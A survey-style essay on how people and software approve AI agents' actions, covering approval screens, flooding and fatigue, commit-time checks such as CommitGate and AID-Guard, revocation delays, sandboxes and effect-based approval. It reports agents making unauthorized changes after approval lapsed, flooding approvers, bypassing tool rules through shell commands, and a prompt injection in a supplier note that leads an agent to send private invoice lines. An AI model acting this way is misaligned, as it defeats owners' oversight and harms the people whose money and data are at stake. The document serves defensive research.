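The ordinary prompt barely helped, which supports the main argument against screens written from untrusted text. But the 0% result depends heavily on the simulated user, who rejected every action that carried a warning. Software could have blocked those actions without showing a card. The test therefore shows that the warnings identified every attack in the set, but it doesn't show whether a person would read the card and refuse. Irshad and colleagues say a study with people is still necessary.

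The warning can also miss a loosely phrased request. If the manager says "pay the usual supplier", simple text matching cannot determine whether the manager meant Lindner.

### What an analyser can promise

A shell command often lacks fields like the recipient and amount on a web form. Weng's original definition of consent integrity requires the screen to show every fact that matters for security. No program can work out all those facts for every possible command, so Weng also defines a weaker version that depends on an analyser, the program that reads the command and explains what it will do.

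In this version, the screen must show every relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser cannot classify an action, the screen must label it uninspectable or high-risk. It must never present a dangerous command as safe. Weng calls a violation a silent approval bypass.

Weng built a prototype and tested it on two public collections of commands written by others. One contains 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype explained the danger in 405 of them, marked 792 as uninspectable and let 133, or 10%, pass without a warning. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype marked 87% of those as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on its list of trusted tools.

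This kind of analyser cannot avoid a trade-off over the length of its list. All 133 silent passes involved a program on the list. A shorter list would reduce silent passes but mark even more ordinary commands as uninspectable, and a longer list would do the opposite. If nearly nine in ten ordinary commands produce the same warning, users will probably stop reading it.

The prototype also leaves out two parts of the definition. It assumes that every action passes through the analyser and that the agent cannot tamper with the screen. A payment gateway such as the studio's has an easier task, because a transfer has a few fixed fields, each with a defined meaning.

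### Studies with people

Two controlled studies from 2026 give some idea of how people respond to accurate approval screens. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers judged an agent's proposed actions, half of which were unsafe. Those who saw a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. A second group also saw the exact arguments of the call and approved 43.3%. Their typical decision took 23 seconds, compared with 16 for the first group.

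That is a much smaller improvement than the simulated approvers showed, and it could be due to chance. With 120 decisions about unsafe actions in each group, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 24 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because each person made several decisions. An accurate screen was also less likely to help in this test, since most of the unsafe actions were unsafe only because of something the agent had done earlier, which the final call doesn't contain. Participants who could also see the earlier steps approved fewer unsafe actions.

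In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action accurately in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Participants who decided on every action themselves still allowed the overreaching actions 40% of the time.

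Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. In this group, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport about a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. A trusted display lets people make such choices knowingly, and some will approve an action they never requested.

Larger but less controlled evidence comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions and found that the average player missed a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of plainly destructive commands. But 64.7% approved `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project, even though the text just above the prompt showed the script would send data to an outside address.

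The players also blocked harmless commands. 45% of them blocked a command to delete a folder of old build files. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless commands.

As Wauters acknowledges, about a third of the commands in the game were threats and the players knew it was a test. Threats are far rarer at work, so people there may be less alert, but they usually have more time and know their projects better, which could help them. The result for `npm run analyze` is still a warning for designers, because most players approved the command even though the necessary information was on the screen.

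*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people deceived through AI agents, also found widespread vulnerability. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort. For the studio, this means a prominent notice showing the new bank account number beside the old one, instead of a long list of fields that includes the change.

### Flooding and fatigue

Even when the screen is accurate, a hostile agent can keep asking until the approver makes a mistake. If the approver misses each deception with probability p and the agent tries n times, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 20%, the agent has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and an 89% chance in ten.

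ASU limits the number of attempts. It allows one open request per session and six calls a minute, merges identical requests, and locks the agent out after three refusals. In Kodathala and colleagues' trials against an imperfect simulated approver, flooding always succeeded without these limits and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. This is close to the 49% in the calculation, which suggests three attempts are too many when each has a fair chance of success.

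Locking an agent out after one refusal would help more, but it would also stop an honest agent that had made a mistake. A better compromise may be to block further requests for the same kind of action until the manager restarts the task.

Honest agents can also wear down their users by asking for approval often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had been too uninformative to support a decision. The researchers conclude that frequent, unhelpful prompts drive people to choose "always allow". If so, a poor display weakens later approvals as well as the current one, because people who learn nothing from the prompts turn them off.

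### The case for asking less often

Supporters of automated approval have strong evidence. In Anthropic's test, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. The 15 models in Kodathala and colleagues' study caught nearly every attack when they were given the trusted display. Models also don't get tired after hundreds of requests. If a model handled routine actions, the manager might give more attention to the few that remained.

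The evidence for that last step is weak. In the simulated day, one group decided on all 18 actions, while another relied on a model that allowed eight and passed on the other ten:

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the request that were blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
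| The user's own standing rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Fewer prompts didn't lead people to block more, and standing rules didn't reliably save time once the researchers counted the time spent writing them. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so the researchers could hardly measure fatigue that builds up over weeks. Writing rules doesn't ensure protection either. Participants chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up.

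Kodathala and colleagues simulated longer-term fatigue by assuming that each prompt made the next approval more likely. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, and in 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, but most of these successes (25% of sessions) came from actions that no longer needed approval.

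Automated approval has other weaknesses. Weng cites an independent test in which Claude Code's automated reviewer missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when the limits of the task were unclear. One model's mistakes can also spread further than one person's, because a deception that fools the reviewer once may fool it for every company that uses it, much as one false screen misled all of Bybit's signers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, criticises automated review for lacking transparency and accountability, and adds that users cannot always control it.

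Even a small rate of wrong refusals matters when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. A model that catches 98% of attacks and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests would refuse about 200 harmless requests for each attack it stopped. If the manager had to review every refusal, they might learn to dismiss the warnings because nearly all of them would be false.

Models are probably the better choice for checking whether a call matches a request, if their input includes the call itself and not only the agent's account of it. They cannot determine whether the manager wants something that nobody requested. In the simulated day, the model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people disagreed about which ones to allow.

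For the studio, this favours having software check every payment and asking the manager only about unusual or irreversible ones, such as the first payment to a new account. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. The agent could therefore save a draft email without asking, but the manager would have to see every recipient on the screen and approve the email before the agent sent it.

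## Checking that an approval still holds at the moment of effect

Suppose the manager reads an accurate screen on Monday and signs the Lindner payment on a phone. The agent requests the payment on Friday, and the gateway confirms that the call is identical to the signed one. Paying may still be wrong, because since Monday the manager may have withdrawn the approval, Lindner may have cancelled invoice 2291 and issued a corrected one, or the company may have moved to another bank.

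In the last case, binding works against the studio. If the signed call contains the account number, a thief can't redirect the payment by editing record 118. But if a bookkeeper enters Lindner's new account there, the gateway still sends the money to the old one, because the manager approved that account.

### Version numbers

Programmers have long dealt with changing facts by making an action conditional on them. Most processors have an instruction called compare-and-swap, which atomically checks whether a value in memory still equals the value the program expects and replaces it only if it does.

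Web servers can do something similar. A server gives each version of a record a tag, and a program that wants to change the record sends the tag back in a header called If-Match. The server makes the change only if the tag is still current. According to the 2014 version of the standard, which Fielding edited, these conditional requests prevent lost updates, in which one program accidentally overwrites another's change.

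Terraform, HashiCorp's program for setting up servers and other infrastructure, applies the idea to whole plans. It can save a list of the changes it would make for a team to review. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that Terraform later makes only the changes in the saved plan, without asking for approval again. Terraform also checks that the plan is still current. In kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a user called apparentlymart explained that Terraform's record of the infrastructure has a serial number that rises with each new version, and that the plan stores the number it started from. If a team reviews a plan made at serial 41 and a colleague's change then raises the number to 42, Terraform won't apply the plan.

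Suppose the studio's payment service could check a record's version before paying. The manager approved the payment when record 118 was at version 7, so the request would include the condition "pay only if record 118 is still at version 7".

| What happens after the approval | Version of record 118 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | The service pays |
| Someone changes the bank account | 8 | The service refuses |
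| Someone changes the account and then changes it back | 9 | The service refuses, although the account is right again |
| The bookkeeper corrects a phone number | 8 | The service refuses needlessly |
| The manager withdraws the approval | 7 | The service pays wrongly |
| Lindner cancels the invoice | 7 | The service pays wrongly |

The two wrong payments happen because the version number covers only the facts in that record. Terraform's serial number has the same limit. Terraform detects changes made outside it when it creates a plan, according to IBM's support pages, but if someone alters a server by hand after the team saves the plan, the serial number stays the same.

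### Five conditions at commit time

The studio therefore has to check the approval and the invoice as well as the supplier record. In July 2026, Santos-Grueiro proposed a rule for this called commit-time authorization. Commit time is the moment at which an effect becomes final at the service that carries it out. The service must confirm five conditions in the same indivisible step as the effect:

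| Condition | What it requires | In the Lindner payment |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An approval covers this effect, and nobody has withdrawn it | The manager's approval still stands |
| Current premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | The invoice is open and Lindner still uses the account |
| Ready dependencies | Any steps that must come first are complete | The agent has checked the order |
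| Exact binding | The request matches the approved effect | The payee, account and amount are the same |
| Eligible path | The route that led to the request is still allowed | The manager has not cancelled the agent's task |

A single approval has to satisfy all five conditions. In logical notation, the rule is ∃J ∀i, meaning that one justification J meets every condition i. The check ∀i ∃J is weaker because it allows different justifications to meet different conditions.

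The difference can cause a wrong payment. Suppose the call names record 118, and one partner approves the payment at version 7. The account then changes to version 8. A second partner approves the payment at version 8 but later withdraws that approval. The weaker check can combine the first partner's live approval with the current version number from the second partner's withdrawn one, and allow the payment even though no live approval covers version 8.

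The rule also avoids some needless refusals. If both partners approved the payment at version 8 and only one withdrew, the other's approval would still be enough.

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that a service following the rule never makes a change without one complete, current justification. The proof assumes that every change goes through the service and that the check and the change happen in one indivisible step. The guarantee that the approval was given at the current version also depends on the sources of the facts being honest.

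### CommitGate and single-use grants

CommitGate is Santos-Grueiro's program for applying the rule. It collects signed statements from the services that own the facts, such as the approval service and the accounting system. The agent can pass along an approval's identifier but can't write or alter the statements. If CommitGate finds a complete justification, it forwards the request. The facts could still change after that, so the service that carries out the request checks again inside its own database transaction.

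A single transaction is enough if one service holds both the approvals and the records it changes. At the studio, the gateway holds the approvals and another company makes the payments. In such cases, the approval service issues a reservation, a short-lived, single-use grant derived from the original approval. The reservation specifies the exact effect and the version of the record. The payment service would use up the reservation in the same transaction as the payment.

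Santos-Grueiro tested this with separate services for approvals and support tickets. The ticket stayed at version 7, and only the approval changed. Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs.

| What happened to the approval | If-Match on the ticket | The program checks both services, then writes | CommitGate with a reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn before the check | Change made | Change refused | Change refused |
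| Withdrawn just after the check | Change made | Change made | Change refused |
| Withdrawn, but another valid approval existed | Change made | Change made | Change made |

Only the changes in the last row had valid approval. In the middle row, CommitGate's own check passed, but the approval service then refused to issue the reservation.

Once issued, a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the payment can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, the limit is 10.2 seconds. A shorter reservation narrows the gap but may expire before a legitimate request arrives. When 16 workers shared one slow client program, almost none finished within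 a tenth of a second. With a separate process for each worker, more than 95% did, if they were changing different records.

Compared with a simpler program doing the same checks, CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a complete request of about 50 milliseconds.

### What models did when an approval changed

A simpler remedy would be to tell the agent about the change and trust it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that made lasting changes to services on a test machine. The instructions allowed the agent to alter a service only while the approval and its original conditions still held. Partway through a task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it was based on.

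The agent then received no signal, had a tool for looking up the current status, or got a factual notice of the change. Each model had 36 runs of each kind without a protective check at the service. The table counts runs in which the model finished the task by making an unauthorized change:

| Model | No signal | Status tool available | Notice | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
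|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 2 | 1 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 23 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 22 | 0 | 12 |

Fable has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused many of its requests.

The three stronger models almost always stopped when they received a notice. A status tool was much less reliable because only GPT used it consistently. All the models had read that they must not act on a lapsed approval, but most seldom checked whether it had lapsed. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it sent the change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive.

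The first column partly reflects the design, because the agent's ordinary reading tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes and it had no way to know about the other 22. Even among the 14 it could detect, Gemma made an unauthorized change in 13 cases, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8. The tasks were also made up, and each was run once per condition, so the counts don't show how often approvals lapse unnoticed in real use.

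Notices can't help if the change comes after the model's last turn. In a test with LangChain, the facts changed while calls were waiting for approval, and LangChain ran the calls without giving the model another turn. All 28 took effect without valid authority. With CommitGate's checks in place, the software refused all 28.

Measuring only whether the agent finished its task would hide these failures. On three tasks from τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, models made 13 changes after the customer's permission had been withdrawn. The official scoring program gave full credit for all 13.

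A refusal doesn't have to end the task. GPT, Fable and Sonnet also fixed software bugs and published the results. In 12 runs, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system, and the service refused every attempt to publish there. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a separately approved test system, as its instructions suggested.

### AID-Guard and lost replies

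*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, August 2026) also checks the exact request and the provider's current state at commit time, and adds rules for what happens next. These rules matter because if the payment service's reply gets lost and the agent tries again under a new approval, the service may pay Lindner twice.

AID-Guard keeps the approval tied to the first attempt until the service returns a definite result. It permits one replacement attempt, and only after the service has confirmed that no payment occurred and that it will reject the first request if it arrives late. Cancelling the retry on the studio's side isn't enough, because the request may already be on its way.

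Tong and colleagues tried this with the test systems of the payment company Stripe and the email service Resend. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled an unfinished payment, rejected a late attempt to confirm it and then accepted one replacement. In another 30, a confirmation and a cancellation overlapped, and the cancellation took effect instead of the confirmation every time. Ten trials with scheduled emails at Resend also produced no duplicates, but this protection lasts only 24 hours because Resend keeps a record of earlier requests for that long.

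CommitGate can choose among several approvals, while AID-Guard follows one approval until its outcome is known. For the studio, lost replies are probably more common than mix-ups between two partners' approvals, so AID-Guard's retry rules seem more useful, though a payment system could use both.

### When a service or a fact can't be checked

Both designs work only if the service that makes the change supports them, and many services don't. Thomson (2025), writing on the mailing list for the HTTP standard, said that support for conditional headers is optional and that there are no plans to add it to most resources. Strauss (2025) added that a server may ignore If-Match for any record it doesn't tag. A developer can therefore send a condition and receive a success message even though the server never checked the condition. Sending a deliberately wrong tag for a test record would reveal this.

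Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover services that can't check and write in one step. AID-Guard can still send them requests, but if a reply gets lost, it neither retries nor issues a replacement, and someone has to find out what happened.

The studio can do part of the job itself if its gateway keeps the approvals, invoices and supplier details in one database. The gateway would check them and record the payment as submitted in a single transaction, and only then contact the bank. AID-Guard handles outside services in a similar way. Withdrawing an approval would stop the payment only if it happened before that transaction. The check can't cover facts that only the bank has, such as whether Lindner's account is still open.

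Other facts aren't in any database. Lindner may have admitted on the phone that half the paper was damaged, or the manager may have begun to suspect fraud. Santos-Grueiro requires the policy to list every fact that matters and guarantees nothing about facts the policy omits. A recorded fact can also be wrong. When a test component falsely reported old facts as current, CommitGate's first check passed on all three systems tested.

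The studio could record some of these facts, for example with a "disputed" box that anyone can tick to stop a payment. For the rest, it has to give approvals short expiry times or ask the manager again.

### Checks that refuse too much

If a system checks whether any part of a record has changed since approval, a corrected phone number will block the action just as a new bank account would. Santos-Grueiro compared broad and narrow checks on nine harmless changes and six harmful ones. Both kinds stopped all six harmful cases. The broad checks, which used counters covering a whole service, also refused all nine harmless cases, while the narrow checks, which covered only the facts relevant to the effect, allowed them.

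The studio should therefore check the account number and the invoice's status, not the version of the whole supplier record. But someone has to decide which fields matter, and any field they forget won't be checked.

Changes can also be refused when several workers try to update the same record. When 16 workers tried at once, one succeeded and the other 15 failed, because the first change made their version numbers obsolete. Longer reservations didn't help. Such refusals would rarely matter for one supplier's invoices, but they could stall agents that share a budget.

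Strict matching reduced task completion more in AID-Guard. When every call was limited to one exact use, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 ordinary tasks instead of 41, and Qwen3 Max completed 25 instead of 42. Most of the extra failures involved an allowed tool called with arguments that differed from the approved ones, so they reflect exact matching more than checks for outdated facts. In a later run, Tong and colleagues allowed limited variation and up to three uses. DeepSeek then completed 22 tasks, up from 12 under exact matching in the same run, and Qwen completed 26, up from 17. None of the 864 attack runs in that comparison caused an unsafe effect.

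### How long a withdrawal takes to arrive

A check at commit time can use only the information that has reached it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system with eight gateways, each holding a copy of an agent's permission. Two receivers each passed withdrawals of that permission to four of the gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways.

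That receiver acknowledged the withdrawal and stored it, but its four gateways kept accepting calls. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 calls took effect after the withdrawal. That proportion only reflects how many calls the researchers had assigned to those gateways. It matters more that the sender saw the same acknowledgement as when everything worked. The researchers therefore count a withdrawal as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and no forbidden effect has occurred during a set period.

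Withdrawing a permission takes time to have an effect, even when every part of the system works. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a gateway that checked for updates every five seconds. It began refusing withdrawn permissions after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. When it lost contact with the source of updates, it refused all requests once its stored information expired. That is safer than continuing to pay, but a network fault would also stop the studio's legitimate payments.

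Speed makes the delay more dangerous. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives the number of actions an agent can take on a withdrawn credential as v × Δt, where v is the agent's speed and Δt is the credential's lifetime. An agent making ten calls a second on a 60-second credential could make 600 calls. A credential limited to n uses allows at most n calls at any speed, so a single-use payment grant allows only one.

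### Effects that can't be undone

Withdrawing a permission may also not stop work that has already started. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) found that actions already scheduled when someone cancelled the agent's task still took effect. In another run, an action took effect even after the system had stopped issuing new permissions for the task. Adding a barrier at the service that performed the action prevented this.

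One procedure for shutting down an agent's authority has three possible results: no further effects are possible, some still are, or it is unknown whether any are. A timeout never counts as success. The result stays unknown if a service offers no way to query pending work, block it, or wait for it to expire.

Even the best result applies only to effects that haven't happened yet. If the bank sends the €400 a second before the manager revokes the approval, revoking it doesn't bring the money back. The studio can ask Lindner for a refund, but Lindner has to agree. An email is worse, because once the recipient has read it, the studio can't undo that.

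The practical remedy is to add a stage at which people can still cancel the action. AID-Guard's trials worked partly because the Stripe payments were unconfirmed and the Resend emails were scheduled for later. The studio could hold each payment for an hour so that the manager can cancel it, then check the approval, invoice and account again just before sending it. If the bank offers only instant transfers, the gateway can hold the request before passing it to the bank.

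## Effects that the approved call does not name

A user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and compile a project again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's entire history. The effects differ because `make` takes its instructions from a file called the Makefile, and the two projects have different Makefiles. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Shall We Approve?* to show what an approver cannot learn from a command. Signing the command or checking it again just before it runs would not help, because the command is the same in both projects.

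### What a command leaves open

A command's effect can depend on several things outside its text:

- Scripts. `python3 setup.py` does whatever the file setup.py contains.
- Hooks, such as the one that added unapproved notes to an approved commit in 9 of Wang's 20 runs.
- Configuration. In one project, a call to a documentation tool used the network because a 123-byte settings file pointed the tool to a remote server.
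- Other people's code. Building a program can run code from any package it depends on, and that code could read the user's login keys.
- The program a name leads to, since `cat` may not be the usual `cat`.

Different commands can also have the same effect. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop `find -delete` or a line of Python from deleting them. Filters based on the text of commands were a factor in 52 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

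A cleverer approver cannot make up for missing information, as with the two payments that had identical records. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 38 requests. Each request had two possible outcomes, one clean and one with a hidden effect, and the information available beforehand was the same for both. The model approved 8 requests and held back 30, so it would have let through 8 hidden effects and stopped 30 clean actions.

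### Why no program can predict every effect

An approver can often find out what a call will do by reading the Makefile first, but no procedure can determine this for every program. Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a given program would ever send a payment. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, sends a payment if the result is "never", and otherwise stops without sending one. The checker's result for this program would be wrong either way, so such a checker cannot exist.

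Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs compute.

The result rules out only a checker that always answers and is never wrong. A checker that is allowed to return "unknown" can be right about many programs, although Weng's analyser had to return an answer of this kind for 87% of ordinary commands. A program can also be hard to check because it downloads its instructions after it starts or behaves differently on certain days.

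### Confining what nobody can predict

Limiting a program is easier than predicting everything it might do. To enforce a limit, the operating system only has to check each request the program makes, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, and refuse any that aren't allowed. A program without network access can't email the studio's unpaid bills to anyone while it runs, even if nobody understands its code.

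Confining a program limits its possible effects but doesn't determine which of them will happen. For example, a program allowed to write to the project folder can also delete everything in it. Most practical remedies therefore combine some confinement with better information about what the program will do or has done.

### Approving the scripts along with the command

One remedy is to include more in the approval. Before asking for approval, the harness can find the program that the command name refers to, collect the scripts and settings the command will use, and store their digests with the approval. If someone then edits a Makefile that the command uses, its digest no longer matches and the harness asks again.

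Zhang and colleagues found that 40 of 111 approval records left out a type of effect, and they built a system along these lines. It reads package files, build scripts, hooks and tool settings, and predicts which of six types of effect will follow. It stores the prediction and the digests before anyone decides whether to approve the call. In the 111 cases, general knowledge of each command would have reduced the number of incomplete records from 40 to 17, and reading the project's files would have reduced it to 13.

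The finished software was then tested on 18 workflows from previously unseen projects, and 17 of the workflows ran. The command alone revealed 77% of the effect types on average. Adding the files raised this to 93% and reduced the number of missed effects from ten to three.

However, the policy they tested required an extra approval in 17 of the 18 workflows. In 9 of the 17 that ran, this approval was unnecessary because the command caused no types of effect beyond those it already implied. The predictions are also coarse. The studio's manager could learn from them that a script uses the network, but not that it sends Lindner a list of unpaid bills. Digests don't help with code the studio cannot see, such as the payment company's.

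### Narrow tools instead of free-form commands

A developer can also give the agent fewer kinds of calls to make. A "pay supplier" tool with three fields can do much less than a command line. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes that each tool declare its effect on the world (none, read, write or destroy), which records it reads and writes, and whether repeating a call is harmless. A tool for updating a calendar event, for instance, declares that it touches only the event whose number appears in the call.

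Software can then check that the user has confirmed every destructive call, that the agent does not repeat a write that is unsafe to repeat, and that it reads a record before changing it.

Tong and colleagues' gateway, AID-Guard, uses stricter declarations. Its maintainers write a contract for each operation, and a request must match exactly one of the effects that the user approved. The format for describing effects ensures that software can always determine whether a request matches, which is impossible for arbitrary programs.

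Someone has to write these tools and contracts, and the agent can do only what their writers foresaw. A tool's code may also do more than its declaration covers. Narrow tools offer little protection if the agent still has a command line. In 77 of the 290 reports, shell commands bypassed the rules for the agent's built-in tools, for example by using `cat` to read a file that the file-reading tool was not allowed to open.

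### Sandboxes with listed files and addresses

Coding agents usually need a command line, and a sandbox limits what the commands they run can reach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined six coding agents in early 2026. Codex and Cursor used a sandbox by default, three others offered one as an option, and OpenCode had none.

A sandbox can block legitimate work while still allowing harmful actions. Sandboxes contributed to 41 of the 290 reports. Some blocked legitimate tests and builds. The harness then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it. And even if the studio limited its agent to the payment company's address, the agent could still ask that company to pay a stranger.

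The researchers also built YoloFS, a file system that asks the user for permission when a command first tries to access a file or folder outside the project. The answer then applies to every command that tries to access that file or folder. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often. A program answered "allow" every time, so the test measured how often users would be interrupted but not how well they would decide.

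### Running the command in a copy first

The harness can also run a command somewhere harmless and see what happens. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that does this in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which is isolated from the user's computer and has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files it changes, which passwords or keys it reads, and which connections it attempts.
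3. It gives a second model the user's request and a report of at most eight kilobytes.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changed workspace. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The command runs only once, so Caper keeps the same result that the model approves. If the preview were a separate run, the command could behave differently the second time.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a counterpart with the same request and command but harmless code. Without approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

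| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented about as much harm as observations, since the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But they left so much uncertainty that the model also blocked most of the harmless commands. When Caper replaced Claude Code's own classifier, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, a more varied set of 682 tasks, the harm rate was 19.7% without approval, 14.8% with the best of six other systems, and 6.7% with Caper. The approval decision typically took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

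The 102 tasks suited Caper because a before-and-after comparison easily reveals a missing or overwritten file. A hostile program could detect that it was in a sandbox and run harmlessly there, delay the damage, or spread it over several innocent-looking commands. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapted to Caper in this way. The method also requires a copy of whatever the command would affect. The studio can copy a folder but not the bank's systems, and a payment company's test system may not behave exactly like the real one.

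Who judges the result also matters. YoloFS holds back all file changes until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command changed so the agent can undo mistakes. The agent restored the files in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage. In one of the other three, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but considered this normal.

On the larger set of 102 tasks, Wu and colleagues found harm in 35.3% of runs with YoloFS. The agent undid nothing in 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. The comparison appears to leave out the user's final review, which could still have caught the damage, but it still supports having someone other than the agent judge the changes.

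*Aegis OS* (2026) reduces the number of approval prompts further. The agent works freely in a copy of the project, and the user approves once, when the software merges the result into the original. The user may then have to review hundreds of changed files at once, which could be as tiring as answering many small approval prompts.

### Approving effects in advance

If the approver specifies the acceptable effects beforehand, software can check a call's effects against them. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents EffectGuard, a system that performs a dry run, shows the user the specific effects, and checks just before execution that the final effects still fall within the approved ones.

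The manager might approve three named companies for the email to "all suppliers with open orders". The check fails if a fourth company qualifies by Friday, but the email can go out if only two still qualify.

The test of EffectGuard covered 1,377 actions that language models proposed in four simulated settings. Approvals tied to a tool, a session or a call's arguments allowed unsafe effects broader than those approved in 7.8% of cases. EffectGuard allowed none and blocked no harmless changes. Locking each approval to a snapshot of the data also prevented the unsafe effects, but it blocked harmless actions. Approving fully resolved arguments, such as exact addresses, was possible in only 49% of cases.

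Under EffectGuard's rule, doing less than the user approved counts as safe. That is usually right for emails, but the rule would also count it as safe if a service marked Lindner's invoice as paid without sending the money.

*Beyond Approved Actions* describes EffectMatch, a system that requires an action's effects to match the approved effects exactly. In its main example, a company's application approves one change to an invoice, from "pending" to "paid". The database has a trigger, a stored rule that makes further changes automatically, and the update causes it to create a notification. EffectMatch runs the update in a transaction that the database can still cancel and records every change, including those made by triggers. Because the notification was not approved, EffectMatch cancels both changes.

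Zhang and colleagues planted faults, such as extra entries and altered values, in three database tasks. Ordinary execution saved all 27 faulty results. A rule that checked the text of the database command also saved them all, because the faults did not change the text. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and saved the nine correct results. It also rejected all 117 faulty results in twelve shopping, support and travel tasks, where it typically added about a millisecond.

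The larger burden is writing the list, because someone has to work out the exact result of each task before it runs. EffectMatch also checks only the parts of a system that its operators have registered. It can compare an outside service's result with the list only after the service has acted, and then stop the steps that depend on that result. The studio could catch an unexpected entry in its own accounting database before saving it, but it could not catch an unexpected email from the payment company before it was sent.

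### Holding back messages and payments

When nobody can reverse an effect, the remaining option is to delay it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps an agent's file changes provisional and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. When the agent finishes its task, the system checks all the actions together, then either saves the changes and sends the messages or discards everything.

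An agent investigating a service failure might read logs that contain a secret key, summarise them, and prepare a message for the team. Each step is normal, but the message may reveal information derived from the key. Across 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect. Approaches modelled on existing defences stopped 14, though the researchers built these versions themselves and did not test the original products.

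Delay can make some tasks impossible to finish in one go. If the agent has to ask Lindner for a delivery note before paying, it can't get a reply while the email is still in the outbox. Someone has to release the email first, and the agent's later actions are then no longer part of the same check.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Cordon's example shows that a sequence of calls can cause a violation even if every call does exactly what it names. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* studies how to show such violations to an approver. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains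 invoice lines that the user did not want to send.

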